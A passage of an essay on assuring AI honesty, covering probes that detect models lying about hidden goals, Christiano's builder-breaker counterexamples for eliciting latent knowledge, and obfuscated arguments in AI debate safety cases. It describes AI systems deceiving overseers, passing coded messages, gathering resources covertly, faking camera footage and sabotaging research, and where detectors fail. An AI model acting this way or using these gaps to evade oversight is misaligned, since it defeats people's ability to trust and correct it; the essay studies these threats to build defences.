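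More data of the same kind may not be enough. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected about 200,000 labelled examples in 12 settings, then fine-tuned models to say whether they had lied. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie in the training data, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on other types. Simply asking a much larger model gave 0.98 or better, which is encouraging for lies that a careful reader of the transcript could spot. The labels were again a weak point, since about a quarter changed when another model rechecked them.

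*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain et al., 2026) suggests matching the probe to the type of deception. A single universal probe improved AUROC by 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each type after the fact would have improved it by 0.108. Matching could help an engineer who has a specific threat in mind, but it helps the SmartVault's owner less, because the owner doesn't know what type of deception to expect.

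### Two models with the same denial

The strongest success so far came in October 2026, four months after the results of Cooney and colleagues. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) assembled 163,016 transcripts, half of them containing a statement that the model had reason to think false. Nearly every transcript itself shows whether the statement is false. For example, a model gives a wrong answer, the user asks whether it answered accurately, and the model says yes. They also used a more flexible probe, which reads six layers of the network and many words at once, whereas older probes often read only one layer and one word.

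The next experiment used two model organisms that both deny having the same hidden goal. One has the goal and is lying, and the other is telling the truth. Their transcripts have the same structure once the chain of thought is removed, but the probe distinguished the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995. At its usual threshold, it flagged 94 per cent of the lies and 3 per cent of the honest denials.

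A human simulator, here a probe that copies the judgments of a person reading the transcripts, would have done well in training, because such a reader could have labelled nearly all the training transcripts correctly. But it would have scored about 0.5 on the two denials, because the reader has no way to tell them apart. This probe was therefore using something that the reader could not see.

The probe might not have been using the model's belief about its goal, though. Only one organism had been trained on that goal, so a probe that responded to familiar subjects might also separate the two. A reviewer would want to see that explanation ruled out. The researchers also knew which organism was lying only because they knew how each had been trained, so the experiment doesn't show that the probe would work where no human knows the answer.

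Testing on falsehoods that nobody planted for the experiment helps with part of this problem. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) uses models whose developers trained them to suppress politically sensitive facts. Asking the same model to classify its own response detected false responses well, and probes were an alternative that took less compute. Hollinsworth and colleagues' probes also worked on well-known models that lie about such topics under pressure. These results make it less likely that detectors work only on artificial lies. However, people already know the suppressed facts, so the results don't extend to an attack based on unfamiliar physics.

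### Two verdicts on the same evidence

Cooney and colleagues sketch how test results could support an assurance claim such as "there is less than a 5% probability" that a model believes it has a goal of copying itself out of its developer's control. The evidence would be how often a detector misses lies in a contest where one team builds lying models and another tries to catch them.

They identify three gaps in this argument. The first team can use only lies it can prove are lies, which may be the easier ones to detect. A capable model might recognise the test and lie more clumsily there than in real use. And the team may train its models with far less computing power than a leading developer uses, so their lies may be less polished. All three gaps are undercutting defeaters for the inference from the test to real use.

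If a reviewer could close those gaps, they could use simple arithmetic to update their estimate of the chance that a model's denial is a lie after the detector calls it honest. The first row below uses the rates from Hollinsworth and colleagues' test of the two denials. The second assumes a detector that is right 65 per cent of the time on both lies and honest answers, which would match the better probe in Cooney and colleagues' test.

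| Detector | Chance of a lie, starting from 50% | Starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Catches 94% of lies, wrongly flags 3% of honest answers | 6% | 1.5% |
| Catches 65% of lies, wrongly flags 35% of honest answers | 35% | 12% |

By Good's measure, a verdict of "honest" from the first detector provides about 4 bits of evidence, and the same verdict from the second provides about 0.9. If the reviewer starts undecided, even the first detector's verdict is not quite enough to meet a 5 per cent limit.

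Assurance may therefore make the doubt less credible for a given model and use. If a developer wants to know whether a particular model is hiding a goal, and has tested the probe on model organisms made from that model, the reviewer could record the measured rates, the assumptions behind them, and a requirement to repeat the test whenever the developer retrains the model. The reviewer should be much slower to accept a reporter meant to reveal tampering that people can't recognise. No experiment in this section measured an error rate for that task, because each one needed known correct answers to score the results.

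In a worst-case review, the counterexample stands because a low measured rate does not show that it cannot occur. Even if a probe works on one model, the breaker can describe another model on which it fails. The builder would need an argument that training cannot produce a human simulator in any admissible scenario, and even an AUROC of 1 on every dataset so far would not establish that.

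## Penalties for dishonest reporters and how unlikely a counterexample may be

More labelled examples cannot rule out a human simulator, because it can agree with a direct translator on every question that people are able to label. Christiano and colleagues therefore looked for ways to favour honest reporters by how they work, not just by what they answer. Their proposals add a penalty to the score that training tries to minimise:

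total score = wrong answers + λ × cost

The penalty is some measure of what the reporter needs to answer, such as its size, and λ is its weight. If the labels are perfect, both reporters match them all, and training should prefer the one with the smaller penalty, however small λ is. If the labels contain mistakes, the human simulator copies them and so fits the labels better, and λ has to be large enough to offset that advantage.

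An engineer could write this as an assurance argument. The claim is that training will produce a direct translator. The rule is that training finds the reporter with the lowest penalty among those that fit the labels, and the premise is that an honest reporter has a lower penalty than a dishonest one. The breaker attacks the premise, so each counterexample below is an undermining defeater. The baseline strategy's evidence, by contrast, could be true and still not support the claim.

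### A penalty on size

A human simulator must contain a model of how people reason, including all their concepts and the connections between them. A direct translator only needs a rule for finding each human concept inside the predictor, so it seems likely to be smaller. Researchers already have ways to keep a network simple, such as weight decay, which pulls its weights towards zero, and stopping training early. The builder can also train a separate reporter for a single topic, such as where the diamonds are. The translator would then have to locate only a few concepts, while the simulator would still need its whole model of human reasoning.

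The breaker replies with a larger predictor. The size of the human simulator depends only on how people picture the world, but the size of the direct translator also depends on how far the predictor's picture is from theirs. Suppose the reporter has to say how many people are in a room. If the predictor represents the room as solid objects, the translation is fairly short. It gets longer if the predictor represents molecules, then atoms, then fields. Some invented sizes show what happens:

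| What the predictor represents | Direct translator (parameters) | Human simulator (parameters) | Cheaper reporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solid objects | 20 million | 300 million | Direct translator |
| Molecules | 100 million | 300 million | Direct translator |
| Atoms | 500 million | 300 million | Human simulator |
| Fields | 2,500 million | 300 million | Human simulator |

The premise that an honest reporter is simpler than a dishonest one holds when the predictor models the world as solid objects or molecules, but fails when it uses atoms or fields. Since the builder promised an honest reporter for every predictor, the breaker needs only one case where the premise fails. An engineer with a particular predictor would want to know which case applies, but this is hard to find out because nobody has managed to build a direct translator and measure its size.

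### A penalty on computation

The human simulator must do a lot of human-style inference to answer even a simple question, whereas the direct translator can look up what the predictor has already computed. The builder could therefore penalise reporters for the computation they use.

A large predictor is a problem here too. If it has 10¹³ variables, answering a question might mean reading a great many of them, and the total computation could be large even if each step is small. But the builder now has a reply that wasn't available for the penalty on size. The simulator's work isn't fixed, because it infers as much as it can, and inference can be extremely hard. The translator reuses the inference that the predictor already has to do to forecast the footage, and larger predictors give it more to reuse.

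For example, the trusted operator exploits one of a hundred weaknesses in the camera software, and a simulator can get the right answer by checking all hundred. If there were a trillion possible weaknesses, looking up the one the predictor had found would be much quicker.

The breaker therefore also has to assume that the inference needed during training is never very hard. Christiano and colleagues agree that perfect inference is impossible in the real world, where a video might show an encrypted message that no reporter could decipher. But such a message doesn't help the builder if the predictor can't decipher it either, because then the translator also gets it wrong. The builder needs training cases that the predictor has solved, that people can label correctly, and that a simulator could solve only with a great deal of computation.

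Nobody had produced such a set of cases, so the premise lacked support. This defeater looks more like a request for evidence than the defeater about size, and the builder could in principle answer it with a clever enough dataset. The builder might not even need honesty to be the policy that uses the least computation. Christiano and colleagues would be happy if the reporter that used the least computation had to work out the honest translation somewhere inside itself, since they think finding any task that requires this is the hardest part.

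### A penalty on reading late variables

The predictor computes the forecast footage after its other variables. A reporter that needs the footage is suspicious, because an honest one could read the variables for the diamond itself, which the predictor computes earlier. The builder can penalize the reporter for all the computation that went into the variables it reads, but must also penalize the reporter's own computation. Otherwise the lowest penalty would go to a reporter that reads only the raw inputs and redoes all the predictor's work.

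Suppose a robber steals the diamond three minutes into the forecast and leaves a fake screen in front of the camera, and the screen tears at minute nine. A direct translator can answer "no, the diamond isn't there" once the predictor has worked out what happens at minute three. A human simulator can't answer until the predictor has worked out what happens at minute nine, because its answer depends on whether people will see the tear.

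The breaker changes the order of events so that the robber rigs the camera at minute one to always show a safe diamond, and later goes through with the theft only if nobody can detect it. At minute one, the predictor can already compute that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not whether it will be safe. A reporter can save time by answering "yes" as soon as it finds either that the diamond will be safe or that people will think so. In training, people can judge every case, so their beliefs always match the truth and the shortcut never produces a wrong answer.

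This reporter differs from the human simulator that the builder was trying to rule out. The penalty could be smaller for an honest reporter than for an ordinary human simulator and still fail, because a reporter that takes whichever shortcut comes first incurs a smaller penalty than either. The builder's argument left out an alternative, a mistake that an engineer would recognise from the two-fault system.

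### Better and worse counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues think some of these counterexamples are weaker than others. They write that the physics example against the size penalty "isn't particularly realistic", and that the breaker couldn't extend it forever because the physical world has only finite complexity. They still find it plausible that translation is complicated for other reasons, because existing networks look complicated inside. They write that the counterexample against the computation penalty "offers much more hope" than all their previous ones.

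Christiano and colleagues see even more room for doubt about the counterexample to a penalty on inconsistency. Suppose two situations are nearly identical, but people could notice the tampering in only one. A reporter that mentions tampering only in that case is inconsistent and can be penalized. The breaker answers that a bad reporter could learn to keep its stories consistent, but they call this argument "very far from watertight". By the end of the report, they are no longer sure that there is a fundamental difficulty rather than a series of technical problems with particular approaches.

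However, none of these strategies passes, because a weak objection is enough to reject a strategy, just as a strong one is. An assurance case would keep the difference, because a reviewer could record one objection as unlikely and another as open until someone supplies a dataset.

### Who has to prove what

The builder may defeat a scenario by showing it is inconsistent, but not by saying it is improbable. How much this favours the breaker depends on who has the burden of proof. In the comments on *My research methodology*, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah asked Christiano how he knows when a failure story is compelling enough that he should go back to designing algorithms. Christiano answered that he treats a story as plausible until somebody proves it implausible, "so I have a pretty low bar".

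He calls a story "plausible" if he sees no contradiction between it and anything he knows about the world, which is a weaker standard than "likely". In one of his stories, an AI system covertly gathers resources and uses them to feed its cameras false scenes. He thinks this kind of thing will probably happen eventually, but the story would count as a counterexample even if he didn't.

An exchange in the 2021 report shows the effect of the burden of proof. The builder proposes that AI assistants help people do science until they understand everything the predictor knows and can label the difficult cases. The breaker replies that gradient descent may find knowledge far more cheaply than people can acquire it through science, even with assistants. For example, a future version of AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, might cost much less to train than a model that could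 also explain why a protein folds as it does. The difference in cost matters because Christiano and colleagues want a method that adds little to the cost of training, so that developers have no economic reason to skip it.

The builder could win by arguing that groups of people doing science can learn anything gradient descent can learn. Christiano and colleagues accept this as a legitimate move, but they don't see how the builder could refute a breaker who answers "no" every time the builder asks whether people could discover some fact in a particular way. If the burden of proof were on the breaker, the breaker would be the one in difficulty, because it would be just as hard to show that no feasible scientific method could discover the fact.

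Some limits do protect the builder. Christiano lets himself reject a story that requires the model to be too weak, for example one where the model can't speak natural language or roughly understand what people want. His method is meant for capable models, and he doesn't think it has to solve alignment for weaker ones.

One commenter asked Christiano how a search for plausible failures differs from a search for anything logically and physically possible. Christiano said the difference isn't great and that nobody needs to draw a firm line. He expects the most plausible remaining failure to become less and less plausible as the work goes on, until it is obviously not worth worrying about. Likelihood therefore serves as a measure of progress over many rounds of his method, even though the builder can't appeal to it within a round.

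### The case for ignoring likelihood

Christiano and colleagues mainly fear methods that stop working suddenly. A method that relies on AI systems being unable to outsmart people could fail very quickly once they can, perhaps with no clear warning until the danger is close. A good record with today's models would then be weak evidence that the method will work on the next ones, much as thirty years of flying was weak evidence that the Nimrod's fuel system was safe.

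The strict rule also saves time. Christiano points out that it is often easier to think of one story about how an algorithm fails than to work out how it behaves in practice. Researchers can think of counterexamples like those to the three penalties without using computers, and they can examine many strategies on paper in the time it takes to implement one. Because a strategy has to work in every case, they can also learn from its failure in a very simple one, such as a world of Bayes nets.

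Another reason in the 2021 report was that models were too weak for many of the relevant experiments. That reason is weaker now because researchers can train a model to hide a belief and then check whether a probe finds it, though they still need to know the right answer themselves.

In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021), the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris argues that people confuse several different reasons for assuming the worst. He credits Mary Phuong with dividing them into reasons to believe that things will go badly and reasons to focus on the possibility that they will.

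When cryptographers design a system for private communication, they assume that an eavesdropper reads every message, though they know this usually isn't true. A system that works under this assumption also works when nobody is listening, and if they can't build one, they learn that they need some other way to keep eavesdroppers out. Shlegeris thinks alignment researchers can make pessimistic assumptions for similar reasons. If someone calls a scenario far-fetched, the researchers can agree and still want a solution that covers it.

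This seems to be the best defence of the builder-breaker rule, and it limits what a counterexample shows. A breaker who wins has given a reason to keep working on the strategy or replace it, but has not predicted that the situation in the counterexample will occur. Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, which announced a contest for new strategies for eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), likewise says that such situations "may or may not come up in practice".

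Another of Shlegeris's reasons for focusing on bad scenarios does depend on likelihood. If extra work makes the most difference when the odds of success are about even, someone who thinks disaster is unlikely should prepare for a world that is worse than expected, while someone who already expects disaster should work on the more hopeful possibilities. He adds that unlikely failures may be worth dealing with because there are so many of them. A terrorist joining the team that labels the training data is improbable, but he thinks there are perhaps a hundred about equally plausible scenarios. Bloomfield and Rushby limit the number of minor doubts for the same reason.

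One of his distinctions counts against applying the strict rule to a particular trained model. A rare gap in people's defences can matter a great deal because a misaligned AI system may look for it, but gradient descent doesn't select models for their ability to hurt anyone. If a few of the models it could find would pass training and then do harm, "what matters is how common they are, not whether they exist at all". If half of the models it could find were aligned and training were equally likely to produce any of them, the chance of getting an aligned one would be 50 per cent.

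By the same reasoning, the size penalty might be valuable to a developer, because it could make human simulators rare without making them impossible.

### Is the standard too high?

Many people tell Christiano that his task is impossible, since any algorithm will surely fail under some conditions. A commenter on *worst case thinking in ai alignment*, whose PhD thesis was about worst-case assumptions, similarly objects that most such assumptions make machine learning problems impossible, whereas many assumptions based on experiments may hold all the way to human-level AI. The impossibility is partly due to the no free lunch theorem, which is roughly that no learning method is better than the others when averaged over all possible worlds, so no method can guarantee good predictions in every one.

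Another commenter replies that this depends on the goal. No learner can guarantee good predictions in the worst case, but it can guarantee low regret, which means doing almost as well as the best of some set of fixed strategies. Asking for a robot that doesn't deliberately murder its owner may be similarly reasonable, though the commenter admits that it "remains to be seen if it's feasible".

When people say that the worst case is easier, they mean that finding the option with the best worst case is usually easier than finding the one with the best average, because each option has only one case to consider. But it is harder to find an option whose worst case is acceptable, and there may not be one. Since the builder needs an acceptable result, the simplicity of worst-case analysis is a good reason to expect a quick answer, but not to expect that an acceptable option exists.

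In his essay, Christiano put the chance of finding a strategy with no plausible failure story at 25 to 50 per cent and called feasibility one of his biggest concerns. He thought failure would also be informative, because it would probably leave researchers with a simple case in which misalignment seems inevitable. For the narrower problem of honest reporting, the 2021 report gives his estimates as perhaps a 50 per cent chance that a solution that works in the worst case exists and a 25 per cent chance of major progress within a year.

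### Throwing away useful methods

The size penalty might work on every predictor that companies build in the next ten years. A researcher who abandons it over a hypothetical case about fields and atoms could end up designing strange strategies for unlikely worlds and leave untested a simple method that would have been good enough. Each round makes this worse if the builder treats the breaker's latest scenario as fact and never checks whether it is true.

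Christiano and colleagues do not want people to discard the methods altogether. They expect a best guess at a practical approach to use many of the ideas that failed, and they think combining several would be important because nobody knows which will still work on stronger models. Experimenters can also use the counterexamples to decide what to measure. For instance, the one about computation suggests measuring how much computation a human simulator would need on a given set of training questions.

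Christiano also wants theoretical and applied work to go on in parallel. He thought there might be an even chance that no big theoretical insights were coming and that only empirical work would matter. He would be "thrilled" if a finished strategy depended on a clearly defined, measurable quantity. An engineer could easily put such a strategy into an assurance case, with the measurement as evidence.

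This answers the charge that the researchers are careless with partial methods, but the game does not record how good a partial method is. A strategy that fails only on an enormous predictor and one that fails on nearly every predictor both lose. Researchers who want to use the better one have to track that difference separately.

### Judging whether a story is plausible

Computer scientists also study worst cases, but theirs are usually things they could write down in full, such as a particular graph on which an algorithm runs slowly. A story about an AI system always leaves out details, so people have to rely on intuition about whether those details could be filled in. Christiano concedes that this is a real difference and that computer scientists' intuitions about hard cases have a firmer basis.

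He replies that some successful fields started this way. Early in modern cryptography, researchers told stories about how someone might learn something about a secret. They only gradually arrived at definitions such as semantic security, which means roughly that an encrypted message reveals nothing useful about its contents. He also thinks people can make the important parts of a failure story exact, such as how a model makes deductions and in what order it tries them, even if the rest stays vague.

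A related worry is that the models in these stories are too simple to be realistic. Christiano replies that a large, messy model is more likely to have some part that is easy to understand, but less likely to have only such parts. If a method works on simple models and fails on complicated ones, researchers can start with the simple ones and then move on to the complicated ones.

Safety engineers also depend on intuition, and the Nimrod's "improbable" leaks show how badly it can go wrong. A discussion that leaves out likelihood still requires judgement, but the question becomes whether a story makes sense rather than how often something will happen. People can sometimes settle that question by argument alone, as Christiano did when he found that a computer could not simulate itself in full detail. This is an advantage for systems that don't exist yet, because they have no records from which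 to estimate a rate.

### The game with probabilities

The builder and breaker can also play without the strict rule. In *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, Abram Demski explains that the game also works for probabilistic conclusions, as long as the builder gives probabilistic arguments for them. The breaker still looks for counterexamples. If the builder thinks a counterexample is improbable, they have to state the assumptions that make it improbable, and the breaker can attack those assumptions.

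Suppose the builder claims that a size penalty has at least a 95 per cent chance of producing an honest reporter. The argument assumes that the predictor is small enough, that the labels are correct, and that training finds the reporter with the lowest penalty. If the builder puts the chances that these are false at 1, 1 and 2 per cent, the total risk is at most 4 per cent, and the claim stands. The breaker then describes a believable way for the predictor to be much larger than the builder assumed. If that persuades the builder to raise the first figure to 10 per cent, the limit rises to 13 per cent, and the argument no longer supports the claim.

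This version of the game closely resembles safety assurance. The breaker's scenario is a defeater whose credibility matters, and the builder has to defend a low estimate of its likelihood instead of just asserting it.

Demski's title refers to what some alignment researchers call deconfusion. *Deconfusion*, a topic page on an alignment forum, quotes the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's definition of the term as making it possible to "think about a given topic without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". Counterexamples can help with this even when nobody has a serious proposal to test, because they reveal assumptions. For example, the breaker's story about the robber who rigs the camera first revealed an assumption that was easy to make, that a predictor always works out what is true before working out what people will think.

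A contest entrant wrote in a review under ARC's announcement that most of the report's value came from seeing the builder-breaker method in action. It made the entrant think through why a particular training strategy might produce a dishonest system.

### The 2022 prizes

The contest offered between $5,000 and $50,000 for a new strategy. An entry had to handle every counterexample so far, so that the breaker would need to say something new about the test case to defeat it, but it didn't have to solve the whole problem. The Alignment Research Center summarised the existing counterexamples as nine features that a difficult world might have, including a predictor of any size, easy inference for the human simulator, and beliefs that the predictor can foresee before it knows the truth. Entrants could also win by showing that some of these features were impossible or contradicted each other, but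 not by arguing that they were rare.

Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that the judges evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people in the first round and awarded $70,000 to eight of them. According to Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, the whole contest received 197 proposals, and the judges gave 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, totalling $274,000. Nobody won the $50,000 prize, which was reserved for an unfamiliar idea that was especially promising or required a new idea to break.

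The organisers grouped about 90 per cent of the entries into families according to the counterexamples that defeated them. These are some of the main ones:

| Proposal | How the breaker defeats it | Award for the best entries |
|---|---|---|
| Reward answers that vary with what is happening, even when the footage looks the same | The reporter varies its answers at random among stories that fit the footage | Honourable mention |
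| Reject a reporter if another model can easily use it to predict what people believe | The reporter is a scrambled human simulator that no other model can use | Honourable mention |
| Reward answers that help another AI system do a task | The reporter hides coded messages to that system in its answers | Prize, if simple codes don't work |
| Require similar answers in similar situations | The predictor stores facts in a form where a tiny change can reverse the meaning | Prize |
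| Compress the predictor's state before the reporter sees it | The most efficient summary keeps what people would believe and drops the rest | Prize |
| Use the reporter to change one fact in the predictor, then check the consequences | The reporter treats the change as a coded signal and makes up what people would expect | Prize |
| Train a series of reporters for gradually stronger predictors | A new predictor starts to represent the world in a completely different way | Prize |

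Sam Marks's entry, which required similar answers in similar situations, gave an appealing example. A robber puts up a screen showing a film of the diamond, taking one second on the first attempt, half a second on the next, then a quarter, and so on. On the tenth attempt, the screen goes up between two frames of the video, so nobody can see it happen. A direct translator gives almost the same answers about the ninth and tenth attempts because almost the same thing happened. A human simulator reports a theft nine times and then says the diamond is safe.

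A penalty on sudden changes would catch this if the predictor represents similar events in similar ways. The breaker imagines a predictor that stores its knowledge as sentences. Adding the word "not" changes a sentence only slightly but greatly changes the world it describes, so an honest reporter's answers would also change suddenly and be penalized.

The coded messages show how the judges graded entries. A reporter might pass information to the other AI system through its choice of words, or through arbitrary answers to questions people can't answer themselves. The organisers thought such opportunities would almost always exist, so entries defeated this way received only an honourable mention. Better entries removed the reporter's choice of wording and required its answers to be consistent. The reporter then had to hide its message in facts that nothing else depended on, such as events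 on the dark side of the moon. The organisers considered this a substantial extra assumption about the world and awarded prizes to entries that forced the breaker to make it.

The prizes therefore allowed for degrees of success in a game that otherwise has only winners and losers, without estimating how likely any scenario was. An entry earned money by eliminating the known objections and making the breaker find another, much as Goodenough and colleagues count defeaters. In their notation, a strategy that handled all nine features would score 9|9, and the breaker's new objection would change that to 9|10.

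The judges admitted making many "fuzzy judgment calls" and applying somewhat different standards in the two halves of the contest. Most entries explored approaches the organisers had already considered, but several contained ideas or counterexamples that were new to them. The Alignment Research Center later released a paper on formalising the presumption of independence, and described this formalisation as an open problem central to its approach to honest reporting.

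## Obfuscated arguments in AI debate

When a breaker defeats a strategy, the builder usually looks for another one. In 2020, researchers working on AI debate, a method of training two AI systems to argue in front of a judge, took a counterexample seriously. Instead of looking for another method, they worked out what would have to be true for the counterexample not to matter, and in 2025 that condition became part of a safety case.

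### Two debaters and a judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate for questions that are too hard for a person to judge directly. Two AI systems take turns making short statements, then a person decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Training rewards the winner. The hope is that telling the truth is the best way to win, because an equally capable opponent will point out any lie.

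Recursive debate lets a judge decide between two AI systems without following the whole argument. One system supports its answer with several smaller claims, and the other picks one that it thinks is false. They repeat this with the chosen claim until they reach one simple enough for the judge to check. A debate therefore follows one path through a large tree of possible arguments. If both sides argue well, the result is evidence of who would have won had the judge gone through the whole tree.

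Irving and colleagues showed that if both debaters play perfectly, a judge with modest computing power can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. But perfect play requires debaters with unlimited computing power, who can always find a false step if there is one.

### A flaw that neither side can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes experiments in which people played the debaters and the judges. Dishonest debaters found several tricks, and the researchers changed the rules to stop most of them. For example, a debater could use an ambiguous word and later choose whichever meaning was convenient. Under the new rules, the opponent can question a saved copy of the debater, which has no information about which part of the argument is under attack and so can't adjust its answer.

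An obfuscated argument is a long argument with a few false steps. Both debaters know that its conclusion is wrong, but neither knows where the mistake is. The researchers had no fix for this problem.

Their simplest example is a debate over whether RSA-2048, a very large number from cryptography, has any prime factors smaller than itself. The honest debater says yes, citing a quick test and a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater picks some number X and argues that there is no factor below X and none above X, so there are none. At least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater probably can't always say which. If it could, it could keep narrowing the range until it found a factor, and factoring numbers this large is thought to be extremely hard.

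Barnes and Christiano doubt that this argument would be a problem in practice, because a judge could learn that factors are hard to find and that failing to find one means little. They were more worried by the physics questions in their experiments, for which they could build obfuscated arguments that looked just like honest ones. To defend an answer this way, the debater picks a related claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50 per cent likely to be true if it is wrong, and argues that the claim supports the answer. The debater then defends that claim in the same way, and so on. After many rounds, the debater either is defending something true or has collected enough false claims to make the wrong answer look well supported. The debater never needs to know which claims are false.

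### One false step in a thousand

Suppose an argument depends on every one of its 1,000 steps, and exactly one is false. If the honest debater has no idea which one and the judge will check only one step, the honest debater can only pick a step at random. This exposes the mistake in one debate out of 1,000. In the other 999, the judge finds nothing wrong. If the judge then declares the dishonest debater the winner, training rewards lying 999 times for every time it punishes it.

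Checking more steps helps only slowly. The table is for a judge who starts out undecided between a sound argument and one with a single false step:

| Steps checked, all of them true | Chance that these checks would have found a false step | Judge's confidence that the argument is sound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 50.03% |
| 100 | 10% | 53% |
| 500 | 50% | 67% |
| 900 | 90% | 91% |

By Good's measure, the first check provides about 0.0014 bits of evidence, and the judge has to check 500 steps to get one bit.

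In an assurance case, the fact that nobody refuted the argument would be evidence for the claim that its conclusion is true. This inference relies on the rule that a capable opponent would have found any flaw. An obfuscated argument is an undercutting defeater for the inference, because it shows that an argument can survive an honest and capable opponent and still be wrong. It doesn't show that any particular conclusion is false, since sound arguments survive too.

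The judge can't solve the problem by rejecting every long argument that might hide a flaw. The honest arguments in the experiments were also long, and a mistake in any of their many steps could have ruined them. One honest argument about icebergs had more than 20 claims after the researchers had followed only one branch to its end. If the judge were this suspicious, a dishonest debater could defeat a sound argument just by insisting that there must be a mistake somewhere.

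Barnes and Christiano concluded that people might be able to trust debate only when an argument is small enough to search or robust enough to be "correct unless it has many flaws". The proposed repair relies on robust arguments.

### Probabilities instead of a flaw

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, gave the second debater an easier job. The first debater, the prover, is called Alice, and the second, the estimator, is called Bob. Bob no longer has to find the false step. He only has to say how likely each claim is to be true. A debate goes as follows:

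1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives the probability that the right answer is yes. Alice gets a small reward, which is larger on average the more Bob's estimate agrees with her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's latest estimate is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into a few smaller claims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the smaller claims.
4. A simple program works out what those probabilities imply for the larger claim and compares this with Bob's earlier estimate. If the two differ in the direction Alice predicted, she gains in proportion to the difference and Bob loses the same amount. If they differ in the other direction, she loses and he gains.
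5. Alice picks one of the smaller claims, ideally the one Bob is most wrong about, and they return to step 2 with that claim. The stakes rise with each round.
6. In the last round, a human judgement takes the place of Bob's new estimates.

Suppose Alice defends a false conclusion with the 1,000-step argument. She splits the argument into ten parts, each of these into ten, and each of those into ten single steps. Bob knows that the conclusion is false but not why. He gives each of the first ten parts a 10 per cent chance of containing the mistake, each of the next ten a 1 per cent chance, and each of the last ten steps a 0.1 per cent chance. These estimates are consistent, so Alice gains nothing by comparing them. She finally picks a step and says that it is more likely to be correct than Bob's estimate of 99.9 per cent. If she knows no more than he does about where the mistake is, she gains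 0.001 in 999 debates out of 1,000 and loses 0.999 in the other, so her average gain is zero.

If Alice did know where the mistake was, she could avoid it and make a profit. The theorem deals with this by letting Bob consult Alice's strategy while he makes his estimates. In practice, Alice and Bob should therefore be copies of the same model, or at least similar models.

### What the theorem needs

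The first half of the theorem is that, whatever strategy Alice uses, some Bob with somewhat more computing power than she has can limit her average reward, and the limit falls as she gives more wrong answers. The second half is that an honest Alice can secure a minimum reward against any Bob, even one with unlimited computing power, if she can answer all the smaller claims herself and her arguments are stable. When these conditions hold for nearly all questions, Alice does best by answering nearly all of them correctly.

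Stability limits how much a conclusion can depend on small errors. Suppose each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong. The argument is ρ-stable if, for every ε and however the errors are combined,

P(conclusion is wrong) ≤ ρ × ε

For example, someone might argue that most published studies support a drug, when two thirds of them do. A quarter of the supporting studies, or a sixth of all the studies, would have to be wrong to overturn this conclusion. If a random quarter of the supporting studies is always wrong, each has a 25 per cent chance of being wrong and the conclusion is certain to fail, so ρ is 4. In the argument with 1,000 necessary steps, the conclusion can be certain to fail when each step has only a 0.1 per cent chance of being wrong, so ρ is 1,000.

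An honest Alice needs stability because a dishonest Bob can use the same trick against her. He can deny a true conclusion while giving each of her 1,000 steps a 99.9 per cent chance of being true. Whichever step she picks, his estimate is off by only 0.001, so she gains very little by being right.

With d rounds of splitting, developers need roughly ρ^d debates before they get a useful training signal. Splitting the 1,000-step argument into ten parts in each of three rounds gives a ρ of 10, so training takes roughly 10³ = 1,000 debates, and the new protocol is no better here than checking steps at random.

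The theorem has other limits. It concerns average rewards over a set of questions, so it doesn't ensure a correct answer to each one. It also proves only that a good enough Bob exists. The proof constructs him with a procedure nobody could run, because each stage requires the right answers. Stability was also hard to define. A footnote in the July 2026 revision of *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* reports that the main theorem of the earlier version was wrong because of how it defined stability, and the revision repairs it.

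### The counterexample in a safety case

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer might use debate to argue that an AI system is safe. The paper comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. A safety case sketch sets out the whole argument, including places for evidence that nobody has yet.

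The system is an AI agent that does AI research inside a company, and the main danger is that it sabotages the research, for example by reporting false results. It works in a datacentre with no outside connection. After a fixed period, perhaps 12 hours, it sends out something like a research paper, and the developers reset the datacentre. Buhl and colleagues make four main claims:

1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game well.
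2. An agent that plays the game well gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. The error rate stays low while the agent is in use, because the developers keep training it.
4. With that error rate, the agent can't cause unacceptable harm.

Obfuscated arguments threaten the second claim. To support it, Buhl and colleagues imagine a process, M, that would be infeasible to run because it consults simulated human judges about every branch of every argument. They need to show that M would usually reach the truth and that debate gives almost the same answers as M. An obfuscated argument would make those answers differ, because M would find the false step and the debaters would not. Buhl and colleagues leave a place for a proof that the protocol prevents this, which they expected prover-estimator debate, then unpublished, to supply.

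Since debate can only approximate M, they also assume that small errors do not change M's answers (the stability assumption). They were not sure how to support this assumption, so they left its evidence box blank.

The counterexample therefore affects several parts of the case:

| Part of the safety case | What it has to do with obfuscated arguments | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption about the protocol | Lying with an obfuscated argument does not pay | A theorem, under certain conditions |
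| Stability claim | Small errors do not change the answer | None yet |
| Open research problems | Find a protocol that does not need stability | None yet |
| Claim about the deployment setting | A few wrong answers cannot do unacceptable harm | Isolation, resets and checks on the agent's papers |

Feakins and colleagues criticize AI safety cases for concentrating on deployment. That criticism applies less to this sketch than to most, because the sketch's central evidence is a theory of how to train the system.

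### Refuted, moved or accepted

The theorem nearly refutes one half of the doubt. If the theorem's conditions hold, Alice can't gain on average by hiding a flaw she can't find herself.

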